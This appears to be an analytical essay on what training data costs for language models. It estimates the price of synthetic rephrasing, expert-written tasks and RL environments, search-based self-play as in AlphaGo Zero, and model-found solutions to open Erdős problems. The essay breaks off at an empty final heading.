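The simplest kind of rewriting is rephrasing. A developer gives a model, called the generator, a web page and asks it to rewrite the page as an encyclopaedia article or as questions and answers. In Tramel's example, the generator rewords a sentence about California's electricity in 2019 but keeps the figures. The generator can be small, because rewording a page is much easier than working out what it should contain. A developer can also ask for new documents, such as textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

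Rewriting is extremely cheap. Tramel estimates that a generator with 3 billion parameters, running on rented Nvidia H100 chips, costs $14 to $35 per billion tokens. A trillion tokens would then cost:

1,000 × $14 to $35 = $14,000 to $35,000

With a 12-billion-parameter generator, the estimate rises to between $46,000 and $87,000. On the newer B200 chips, the small generator would cost only $750 to $3,700. These figures are estimates, not measurements, by an employee of the company that makes the chips. They also leave out staff, filtering and the computing needed to process the original pages. But they would have to be too low by a huge factor to approach the $1.6 billion it would cost to pay people to type a trillion tokens at Kandpal and Raffel's rates.

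Training on the rewritten text takes much more computing than producing it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generator, while training on it takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If a 3-billion-parameter model generates the text and a 70-billion-parameter model trains on it, generation adds about 1.4% to the computing needed for training.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models to measure how much rewritten text helps. Models that saw only rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and models that saw only generated textbooks did worse. But on large datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with 5 to 10 times less training. Using a model larger than about 8 billion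 parameters to write the synthetic text did not reliably help.

The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, however. Rephrasing a messy page also cleans it up, and a developer could get part of that benefit by choosing better pages. The advantage also seemed smaller for larger models. Training repeatedly on model output can make models worse, a problem known as model collapse, but Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it after one round of training on rephrased text.

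In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how much rewriting can add to a fixed amount of text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrased each of 164,000 web documents, 200 million tokens in total, up to 32 times. At 32 versions, the result was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much original text. The model wrote about 3.7 billion tokens to replace 96 million fresh ones, or 39 for each. At Tramel's prices for a small generator, replacing a trillion fresh tokens at that rate would cost between $550,000 and $1.4 million. This is still cheap, but paying for more versions seemed unlikely to raise the factor much above 1.48.

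Joining the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the factor to 1.64. Another method raised it to 1.80 by splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated reasoning that leads from one piece to the next. But the generator was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge from its own training data. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this doesn't explain all of the gain.

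*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using no outside generator. The method finds pairs of related documents in the training data, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. It trains a model to write the second document from the first, then applies this model to the whole collection to generate new documents. These are more than paraphrases, because the model learns how people write about the same idea in different forms.

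They compared this with repeating the original text 20 times, and with training on up to 20 times more distinct text. The method recovered "up to 60%" of the gain from the extra text, measured by average accuracy on question-answering tests. The share was 42% in the smallest experiment and 58% in the largest, which trained a 6-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. In that largest run, the method raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the extra text, but it recovered only about a quarter of the gain on two standard measures of how well the model predicts unseen text.

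The comparison at the trillion-token scale was also less demanding than it sounds. Yang and colleagues had only 482 billion distinct tokens, so the model given more distinct text had less than ten times as much, rather than 20 times. They argue from a smaller test that this made little difference. The model that repeated its text 20 times was probably a weak baseline too, because repeated tokens lose value quickly. Still, these runs are far closer to real training than most research on scarce data, and the method improved on plain repetition in all three experiments.

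### How long the savings last

The table shows how much extra time each result would provide if demand for training text kept growing 2.4-fold a year. It assumes the results hold at full scale, which is uncertain.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words during training | 1.3 times | 4 months |
| Rephrasing every document 32 times | 1.48 times | 5 months |
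| Inserting generated reasoning | 1.80 times | 8 months |
| Strong weight decay and five models | 3.75 times | 18 months |
| An infinitely large model, by the scaling law | 8.5 times | 29 months |

Some of these methods can be combined. For example, rewriting still helped when Kim and colleagues also used ensembles. A developer might therefore delay the shortage by a few years, though the largest savings in text need more computing than the developer could afford.

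None of these methods exceeds the quality of human text by itself. Repetition shows the model the same examples again. A larger model only predicts human text more accurately. Rephrasing aims to preserve the content, and writing from related documents draws on connections people have already made. Inserted reasoning comes closest to adding something new, because it tries to fill in steps the writer didn't write down. But the generator guesses these steps, and the method doesn't check whether they are right.

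## What expert work and training tasks cost

A developer that wants to teach its model a skill can pay people who have that skill when examples of it aren't on the web. Some write demonstrations, which are complete worked examples, such as a lawyer's review of a merger with the reasoning spelled out. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers when there is no single right answer. Developers also buy tasks and the environments in which models attempt them.

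### How the purchases enter training

Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to predict each token of the expert's example, much as it learned to predict web text. Developers can train on a single good example without building a verifier. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that fine-tuning is more practical than RL when good solutions are easy to produce but hard to score reliably. A founder added that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is difficult to run.

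Tasks and rubrics are used in reinforcement learning (RL), where a grading model can score the rollouts against a rubric. SemiAnalysis reports that experts design the tasks, write the expected solutions, decide what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's answers. People still write most rubrics, though a few companies are trying to have models write them.

Developers can also turn successful rollouts into demonstrations. According to SemiAnalysis, they save records of past rollouts and use them in "mid-training", a further round of next-token prediction that prepares a model for RL. An environment the developer has already paid for can therefore supply training data for later models.

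A demonstration is only as good as the expert who writes it, whereas tasks can yield data above the human-quality ceiling, as the first section explained.

### Current prices

This market is mostly private. The task and environment prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026, except those for website replicas, which come from SemiAnalysis. The hourly rate comes from *Startup Mercor pays over $1 million a day to experts in various fields* (2026), in which the Ukrainian finance site Minfin relays reporting by Business Insider.

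| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| An hour of an expert's time | Up to $100, paid to the expert |
| A task | $200–2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| A replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| A replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights to a task or environment | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

The hourly rate is a maximum. In February 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers to train AI models, was paying over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors. That is about $50 a day each, so most of them must have worked only occasionally or for much less than $100 an hour.

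The developer also pays the recruiter. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports that contractors receive about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue, so the developer pays about $150 for an hour of work that earns the expert $100. At that rate, the usual price of a task would buy between 1.3 and 13 hours of expert work. The rare price of $20,000 would buy about 133 hours, or more than three weeks full-time. The actual hours are probably fewer, because the price also has to cover engineering and checking.

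Website replicas are cheap partly because sellers hire overseas developers to copy the pages. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of replicas for ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. Three hundred replicas at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, a small amount for OpenAI. However, a researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many replicas are buggy, AI-written copies that are useless for training.

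A $300,000 replica that supports 300 tasks would add $1,000 to the cost of each, about as much as a typical task costs by itself. Coding tasks usually avoid this expense because an existing software project and its tests can serve as the environment.

Exclusive rights keep rivals from training on the same material, but the buyer pays the full cost of work that several developers could have split. The advantage may also be brief. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that rivals can recover much of the value of training data by training on a model's public output. He thinks this is why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

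Current prices may be below the full cost of production. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supports many young suppliers so that competition will lower prices, and that the suppliers' investors bear part of the cost.

Much of the expense comes from managing the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but supervising them and controlling quality is. A researcher worried that contractors would hand in a chatbot's work as their own. Very difficult tasks need a further check, because a task may be impossible if every rollout fails. The seller may have to pay a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

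### Whether cheap tasks waste computing

The first section used an estimate by Erdil and colleagues that one task takes $2,400 of computing over its life. They based it on the retail price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A rollout on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software bugs, used about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience newer training tasks took about 100,000. Rollouts were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens by mid-2026:

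500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400

With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, as in August 2025, all five runs cost $480 in total. This matches the advice at the time that paying much less than about $500 for a task was inefficient.

Mechanize argues that a developer needs both good data and enough computing power, and that too little of one wastes the other. A developer that pays $100 for a carelessly made task will still spend $2,400 training on it, and the model may learn little. Mechanize predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. It also expected them to move from computer-generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time specialists who spend months on the work. Mechanize itself sells tasks of this kind.

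Expensive computing is a reason to pay for better tasks, but the tasks needn't cost about as much as the computing. Suppose a better task lets the model learn as much with 10% less computing. On a task that takes $2,400 of computing, this saves $240, so the developer should pay up to $240 more for it. If the better task halves the computing, the limit is $1,200. The right price depends on how much task quality speeds up learning, and Erdil and colleagues offer no measurements of that.

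The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached a lower figure in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), before he knew of their article. He estimated that a long software rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them on each task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. He too thought it could be reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on the environment.

Replying to a commenter, Greenblatt agreed with the direction of Mechanize's article but thought it overstated what developers would soon pay for an average environment, by perhaps ten times or more. The two estimates use similar numbers of rollouts and differ mainly in the cost per rollout, which is $7.50 for Mechanize and at most $1 for Greenblatt. He expected many tasks to be shorter, and noted that retail prices could easily be three times what the computing costs the developer. He also expected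 total spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL computing, because developers can buy more chips from an established industry but can't produce more good environments as quickly.

The markup may be larger than he assumed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, as the technology site Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its revenue was about 6.8 times that expense. At that ratio, $2,400 of computing at retail prices would cost the developer about $350.

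Erdil and colleagues chose the retail price because a developer that uses its chips for training can't sell the same computing to customers. Anthropic states in its filing that customers want more computing than it can supply. For a company in that position, $2,400 may be closer to the revenue it gives up, even if it pays much less for the chips.

Barber and Denain collected prices from about half a year after Mechanize's prediction. Most tasks cost less than the few thousand dollars Mechanize had expected, but many cost more than Greenblatt's objection would suggest. The occasional $20,000 task fits his view that companies would pay a lot for some high-quality environments but much less for the average one.

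### When people cost more than computing

Mechanize's figures make computing the larger cost, but Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. One of their cases is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model trained with RL on about 140,000 examples, using $500,000 of computing. If a human expert had labelled each example for $100, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much. Their other case, SkyRL-SQL, is a small project that trained a model to turn questions into database queries. It used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which they estimate would cost $60,000.

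Dividing these totals by the number of examples shows why the results differ so much from Mechanize's. The Mechanize rows below use the task prices from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Case | Computing per example or task | Price of the example or task | Price ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-SQL | $0.60 | $100 (assumed) | 167 |
| MiniMax-M1 | $3.57 | $100 (assumed) | 28 |
| Mechanize's task, one run | $480 | $200–2,000 | 0.4–4 |
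| Mechanize's task, five runs | $2,400 | $200–2,000 | 0.08–0.8 |

The cost of human work varies much less between these cases than the cost of computing. An expert's label can easily cost more than a few short rollouts, but when a model uses half a million tokens per attempt at a software task, the computing can cost more than the task's author was paid. As developers move to longer tasks, computing should make up more of the total cost, unless the cost of writing the tasks rises just as fast.

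Zhu and Kang point out that even if they had overestimated the price of human data tenfold, it would still cost more than computing in both of their cases. But MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs, and the $100 price applies only if people labelled the examples. If MiniMax obtained the examples for less than $3.57 each, for example by having another model produce the answers, computing was the larger expense.

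Zhu and Kang also find that in 2024 the main data-labelling companies earned about 3.1 times what it cost to train six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenue total includes all of these companies' earnings, from any customer and for any purpose. The training total includes only the computing for final training runs, and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. The revenues are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million in 2024 for Scale AI, then a leading supplier, while SemiAnalysis gives more than $1.4 billion.

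Their growth figures are harder to accept. They report that data costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while computing costs rose 1.3-fold, and they attribute the increase largely to Mercor. But Mercor's annual revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, far too little to explain an 88-fold rise in a total that includes Scale AI. The 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would make it a poor guide to total spending.

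### What the companies spend

Company accounts also include the cost of experiments and failed runs. Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Its computing cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. The site's breakdown of the filing does not list training data separately.

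Anthropic's accounts for 2025 provide an upper limit on its spending on outside data. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts total operating expenses at $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to computing and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion also had to cover salaries, marketing and all other expenses, so Anthropic probably spent far less than that on outside data.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the next twelve months. Spending $500 million in half a year would be about 8% of the $5.93 billion. This is close to the one-tenth that Greenblatt expected, although he compared environments only with RL computing. He also calculated that $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Barber and Denain note that OpenAI's research computing was likely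 to be larger still, at a projected $19 billion for 2026.

Mercor's revenue gives some idea of how much developers pay for human expertise. Zhidongxi, relaying another report by The Information, puts it at $614 million for the first half of 2026, with about 91% coming from companies that develop AI models. That is about 7% of Anthropic's computing bill for the same months, even though Mercor also serves OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Contractors receive two-thirds of the revenue, or roughly $410 million. At $100 an hour or less, this paid for at least 4.1 million hours of work, or about 4,000 people working full-time for six months.

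Mercor was growing fast, and its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay Mercor, or more than $4 million a day. SemiAnalysis estimates that Surge, another supplier, has revenue of close to $1 billion a year. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing.

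Zhu and Kang's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for the whole budget of a frontier developer. But these budgets understate the cost of data, because developers also make data themselves. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI is building its own team of human experts, partly to avoid the suppliers' margins. Developers also use part of their computing to generate and filter training examples. Transformer cites unsourced guesses that this takes around 20% of computing.

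Twenty percent of Anthropic's $5.93 billion would be about $1.2 billion in six months, more than twice the $500 million for environments. Twenty percent of OpenAI's $19 billion would be $3.8 billion a year. These guesses may be well off, but some of what the companies report as computing is spending on data, because the first section's cost account includes a model's attempts and the checks on them in the cost of data.

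### Tasks built by models

If models could build training tasks, developers would need to buy fewer. Software is the easiest place to start because programmers have already published problems, solutions and tests. SemiAnalysis describes an automated process that turns these into SWE-rebench, a collection of Python training tasks.

The process starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A filter keeps changes that the project accepted, that come with a clear description of the problem, and that add or alter tests. A language model then reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing the software. A program runs the tests before and after applying the programmer's fix, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing that worked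 before. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about 4.7% of the original changes.

SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by adding bugs to working software. A model may introduce a subtle error or undo a past improvement, while simpler programs make mechanical changes such as swapping the two branches of a condition. The method can also combine several small bugs into a harder task. A bug becomes a candidate task only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

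These methods work at a useful scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $4.9 million and $49 million. SemiAnalysis expects the leading developers already use similar pipelines, probably on private code as well. It believes some buy failed start-ups to get more private code, so the human work from which models build tasks can be scarce.

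Erdil and colleagues object that generating tasks by computer makes them less varied and less informative. How much this matters depends on the cost of computing. Suppose an automatically generated task costs $1,000 less than a handmade one. If training on it uses $2,400 of computing, the developer still saves money unless more than about 42% of that computing is wasted. At $350 of computing, the automatic task is cheaper even if all of the computing is wasted, although the model then learns nothing and the developer still needs another task.

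In September 2025, Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed that creating a good new kind of environment takes human engineers a few days, and that AI systems might reliably complete work of that length in about three years. He expected them to take over gradually, helping people more and more in the meantime. Mercor already seems to rely heavily on AI. It spends three times as much on running models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), though the salary figure presumably excludes contractors' pay.

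### Where experts are still needed

Most fields lack a record like GitHub's of problems with automatic tests. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. He told Transformer that this work needs expert attackers, and that there are "only so many" of the best to hire. He warned that companies trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop". Recording experts at work is probably no substitute, because current training methods need more structured material.

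McIntyre sells environments, so he can charge more if experts are scarce. His account also seems to conflict with the founder's statement that experts aren't hard to find. Both could be right about different fields, since there are many accountants but few people who can break into the best-defended AI systems. Scarcity matters most for the hardest tasks, which may need one specialist to write them and another to confirm they can be done.

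The breadth of human work is another obstacle. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. He points to job advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic securities filings or write market research templates. He doesn't explain how he arrived at "hundreds". If 300 experts each worked 40 hours (an assumed figure) at $150 an hour, one skill would cost $1.8 million, and $1 billion would cover about 550 skills. A model that carried over more of what it learned from one skill to the next would need fewer experts.

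Mercor's chief executive claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that as models improve, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". This is a sales argument, but it is plausible for training tasks, because a model that has mastered easy tasks needs harder ones, which fewer people can write.

Mercor appears to expect human labour to make up a smaller part of its prices. According to Zhidongxi, the company forecasts that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs, mainly contractors' pay) will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% by 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of every dollar customers pay, compared with about 67 cents now. Their total pay could grow only if Mercor's revenue rose by more than half.

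## Producing better-than-human answers by search

An expert can often write a problem that no expert can solve. To find a solution, a developer can have a model attempt the problem many times, keep the attempts that a verifier accepts, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. This loop is the best-proven way to produce training data of higher quality than humans can. DeepMind first showed that it works in Go, where running it was cheap. Developers now use it in mathematics and programming, where one accepted solution can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars.

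### Self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played only against itself. When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program, they gave cost as one reason for not using human examples, since for some problems human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable".

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program that combines a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position, gives a probability for each possible move, and estimates who will win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. The moves the search visits most often are usually much stronger than the network's first choice. The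 program plays this way until the game ends, then scores the board.

Training adjusts the network to reduce this error:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The network's move probabilities before the search are p, and the search's are π, so the second term pulls p towards π. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

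The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 out of 60 online games against the strongest professionals.

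AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 of Google's TPU chips played the games and 64 newer ones trained the network, so almost 99% of the chips were producing data.

| Game | Games played | Training time | Chip time per game |
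|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 3.7 seconds |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 9 seconds |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 29 seconds |

The last column divides the running time of the 5,000 chips by the number of games. At an assumed price of $1 per chip per hour, the chess games would have cost $45,000 in total, or 0.1 cents each, and the Go games $170,000, or 0.8 cents each. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours.

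### Why these games were cheap

DeepMind gave its programs perfect knowledge of the rules, so they could work out where any sequence of moves would lead and determine the winner from the final position. The usual human scoring rules for Go don't give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the Go programs trained with a version that a computer can apply to any position. AlphaGo Zero also resigned games that looked lost, to save computing. DeepMind checked this shortcut by having it play a tenth of its games to the end, and kept the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5%.

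Self-play also provides tasks of the right difficulty at no extra cost. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the player, so each side wins about half the time, and nobody has to write harder problems as the program gets better.

AlphaGo Zero's games did not take more computation to produce as they improved. It ran 1,600 simulations per move both when it played like a beginner and when it played better than any human. Language models have not had this advantage so far, since their rollouts were growing about fivefold a year when Erdil and colleagues made their estimates.

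### The same loop in language models

For a language model, a rollout takes the place of a game, and a verifier takes the place of the rules. A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores each rollout against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, and one rollout out of 64 succeeds. The success has an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so the update mainly reinforces the successful rollout. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and no rollout is reinforced.

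This is the reason for the minimum pass rate of 2 to 3% that Barber and Denain heard in their interviews. At that rate, 73% to 86% of groups of 64 attempts contain at least one success. If the model succeeds once in 64 attempts on average, 37% of the groups contain no successes.

Tasks below this minimum can still be useful later. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. After some training, it starts to solve tasks from the first group. Another said that tasks should draw on the same skills, so that progress on one helps with the next. A well-planned collection can thus provide some of the increasing difficulty that an improving opponent provides in Go, but the developer has to buy or build the collection.

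### What a success costs

If a verifier can recognise a right answer, the average cost of a right answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the pass rate. The table uses $7.50 per attempt, which is what Erdil and colleagues expected a long rollout to cost, and leaves out the costs of checking answers and building the task.

| Pass rate | Average cost per success | Budget for a 95% chance of a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
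|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $75 | $218 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 64 | $480 | $1,430 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $75,000 | $225,000 | 0.6% |

At low pass rates, the number of attempts needed for a success varies widely, so a developer that wants to be fairly sure of getting one has to budget about three times the average. The $7.50 is a retail price, and a developer running its own model might pay only a fraction of it.

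Training in stages should cost less than brute force. Suppose that training on easier tasks raises the pass rate on a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 64. The cost of solving the hard problem then falls by about $74,500, enough to pay for 155 successes on tasks that the model solves once in 64 attempts. The improved model can also apply the same skills to other hard problems.

Brute force may also fail completely, because the pass rate on some problems is nearly zero. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the set and concludes that 100 more attempts would not solve many more of the problems. A developer in this position needs a better model, an easier way to approach the problem, or longer attempts.

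### Thinking longer and training on the result

A model can also improve on its usual answers by using more computation on each one. Iterated distillation and amplification uses these better answers as training data. In the amplification step, the model gets more time, or the help of other copies of itself, and produces something better than its first attempt. In the distillation step, the developer trains it to produce work of that quality quickly. The improved model can then start another round.

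AlphaGo Zero worked this way, with search as the amplification. Its results also show how incomplete distillation can be, because much of the program's strength still came from searching during play after 29 million games. A gap of 200 points on the Elo scale means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The finished program had a rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its first choice without any search, had a rating of 3,055. That was slightly below the rating of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which did use search.

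In late 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that letting a reasoning language model think longer, using 100 times more computing per answer, typically raised its score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%. AIME is a mathematics contest for American school students.

Longer thinking is an inefficient way to get right answers to questions that the model can sometimes answer quickly. If a short attempt uses one unit of compute and succeeds 20% of the time, a right answer takes 5 units on average. If a long attempt uses 100 units and succeeds 80% of the time, a right answer takes 125, or 25 times as much. Many short attempts are therefore more efficient here, provided a reliable verifier can identify the right answers. This advantage may disappear on the hardest questions, which matter most for superhuman data, because a model may never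 get them right in a short attempt, however often it tries.

Longer thinking also helps when no cheap verifier exists. If a developer trained on the answers without checking them, four in five of the short answers would be wrong, compared with one in five of the long ones. That is still a lot of errors to train on, and the 80% accuracy may not hold on questions nobody knows the answer to.

Davidson, writing for Forethought, expects AI systems to use this method to produce demonstrations better than the best human ones, but he warns that it will take a lot of scarce computing power.

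### The price of solving an open problem

Actual prices for superhuman results became available in September 2026, when Epoch AI published FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), solving any of them should merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

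Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

At a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, each solution costs about $10,000. The actual run cost slightly more per solution. OpenAI had not yet published a price for Astra, so Epoch AI tracked its spending at Sol's price, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The attempts that hit the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra had also solved a third problem for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. At the true prices, the run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems,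 or roughly $12,000 each.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings. These brought the number of solved problems to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
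| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Nearly all the money was spent on attempts that failed. The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Someone who knew in advance which attempts would work could have solved all five problems for under $1,600.

This matters when a developer announces a price. In August 2026, OpenAI presented new results on ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's rates. If that sum covers only the attempts that worked, the comparable figure for Epoch AI's five problems is $1,600, not $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about evidence of this kind, that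 "Successes are announced and failures are not."

Most of these problems were clearly too hard for training Astra with RL, and two were too easy. If all 56 unsolved problems had a pass rate of 1 in 64, the chance of no success in 172 attempts would be only 7%. Their average pass rate is therefore probably below 2%, which is less than the working minimum for RL. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so it would learn nothing from those attempts under GRPO either. Only three of the 61 problems with repeated attempts had a mixture of successes and failures. The attempts used different budgets and settings, and three or four tries per problem is very few, so these pass rates are uncertain.

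The price includes writing proofs in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the argument. After an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of these lines were needed because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the original proof could simply cite. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it could not formalise within the budget.

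These prices are already dated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's page, records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A stronger model or a larger budget could evidently solve some of the problems on which Astra had failed.

### What one solution is worth as training data

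By the standards of mathematical research, $10,000 or even $44,000 is cheap for one of these solutions. At the $150 an hour that a developer pays for an expert, $10,000 buys 67 hours of work, but mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers where no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property. Erdős conjectured that no set of the same size could have a largest number smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor, and Astra disproved this.

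The solution is probably worth much less as training data, because it is one example and today's models usually need many to learn a new idea. Davidson makes this point about machine learning, where models have learned major techniques from huge numbers of tutorials, discussions and programs that use them, and not just from the original papers. To teach a model the idea behind Astra's counterexample, a developer might have to generate many problems that use it.

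The value also depends on which model is being trained. A proof of problem 126 adds little to a model that already finds one every time, though training on it might help the model find the proof faster. It would be more useful to a weaker model that has never solved the problem. Not all repeated solutions are redundant. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. The full record of an attempt may be worth more than the finished proof, because it includes the ideas that failed.

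A $10,000 solution costs at least five times as much as most training tasks, and it provides only one worked example, while a task can support hundreds of rollouts. A developer would also need many solutions, and buying one for each of the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek used for one model would cost about $250 million.

Bloom's website also doesn't have 25,000 suitable open problems. Once a model has solved the good ones, someone has to think of more, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Publishing a solution also lets every other developer train on it for free. A company might still pay for solutions for their mathematical value or the publicity, and treat the training data as a by-product.

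### How much a model learns from a rollout

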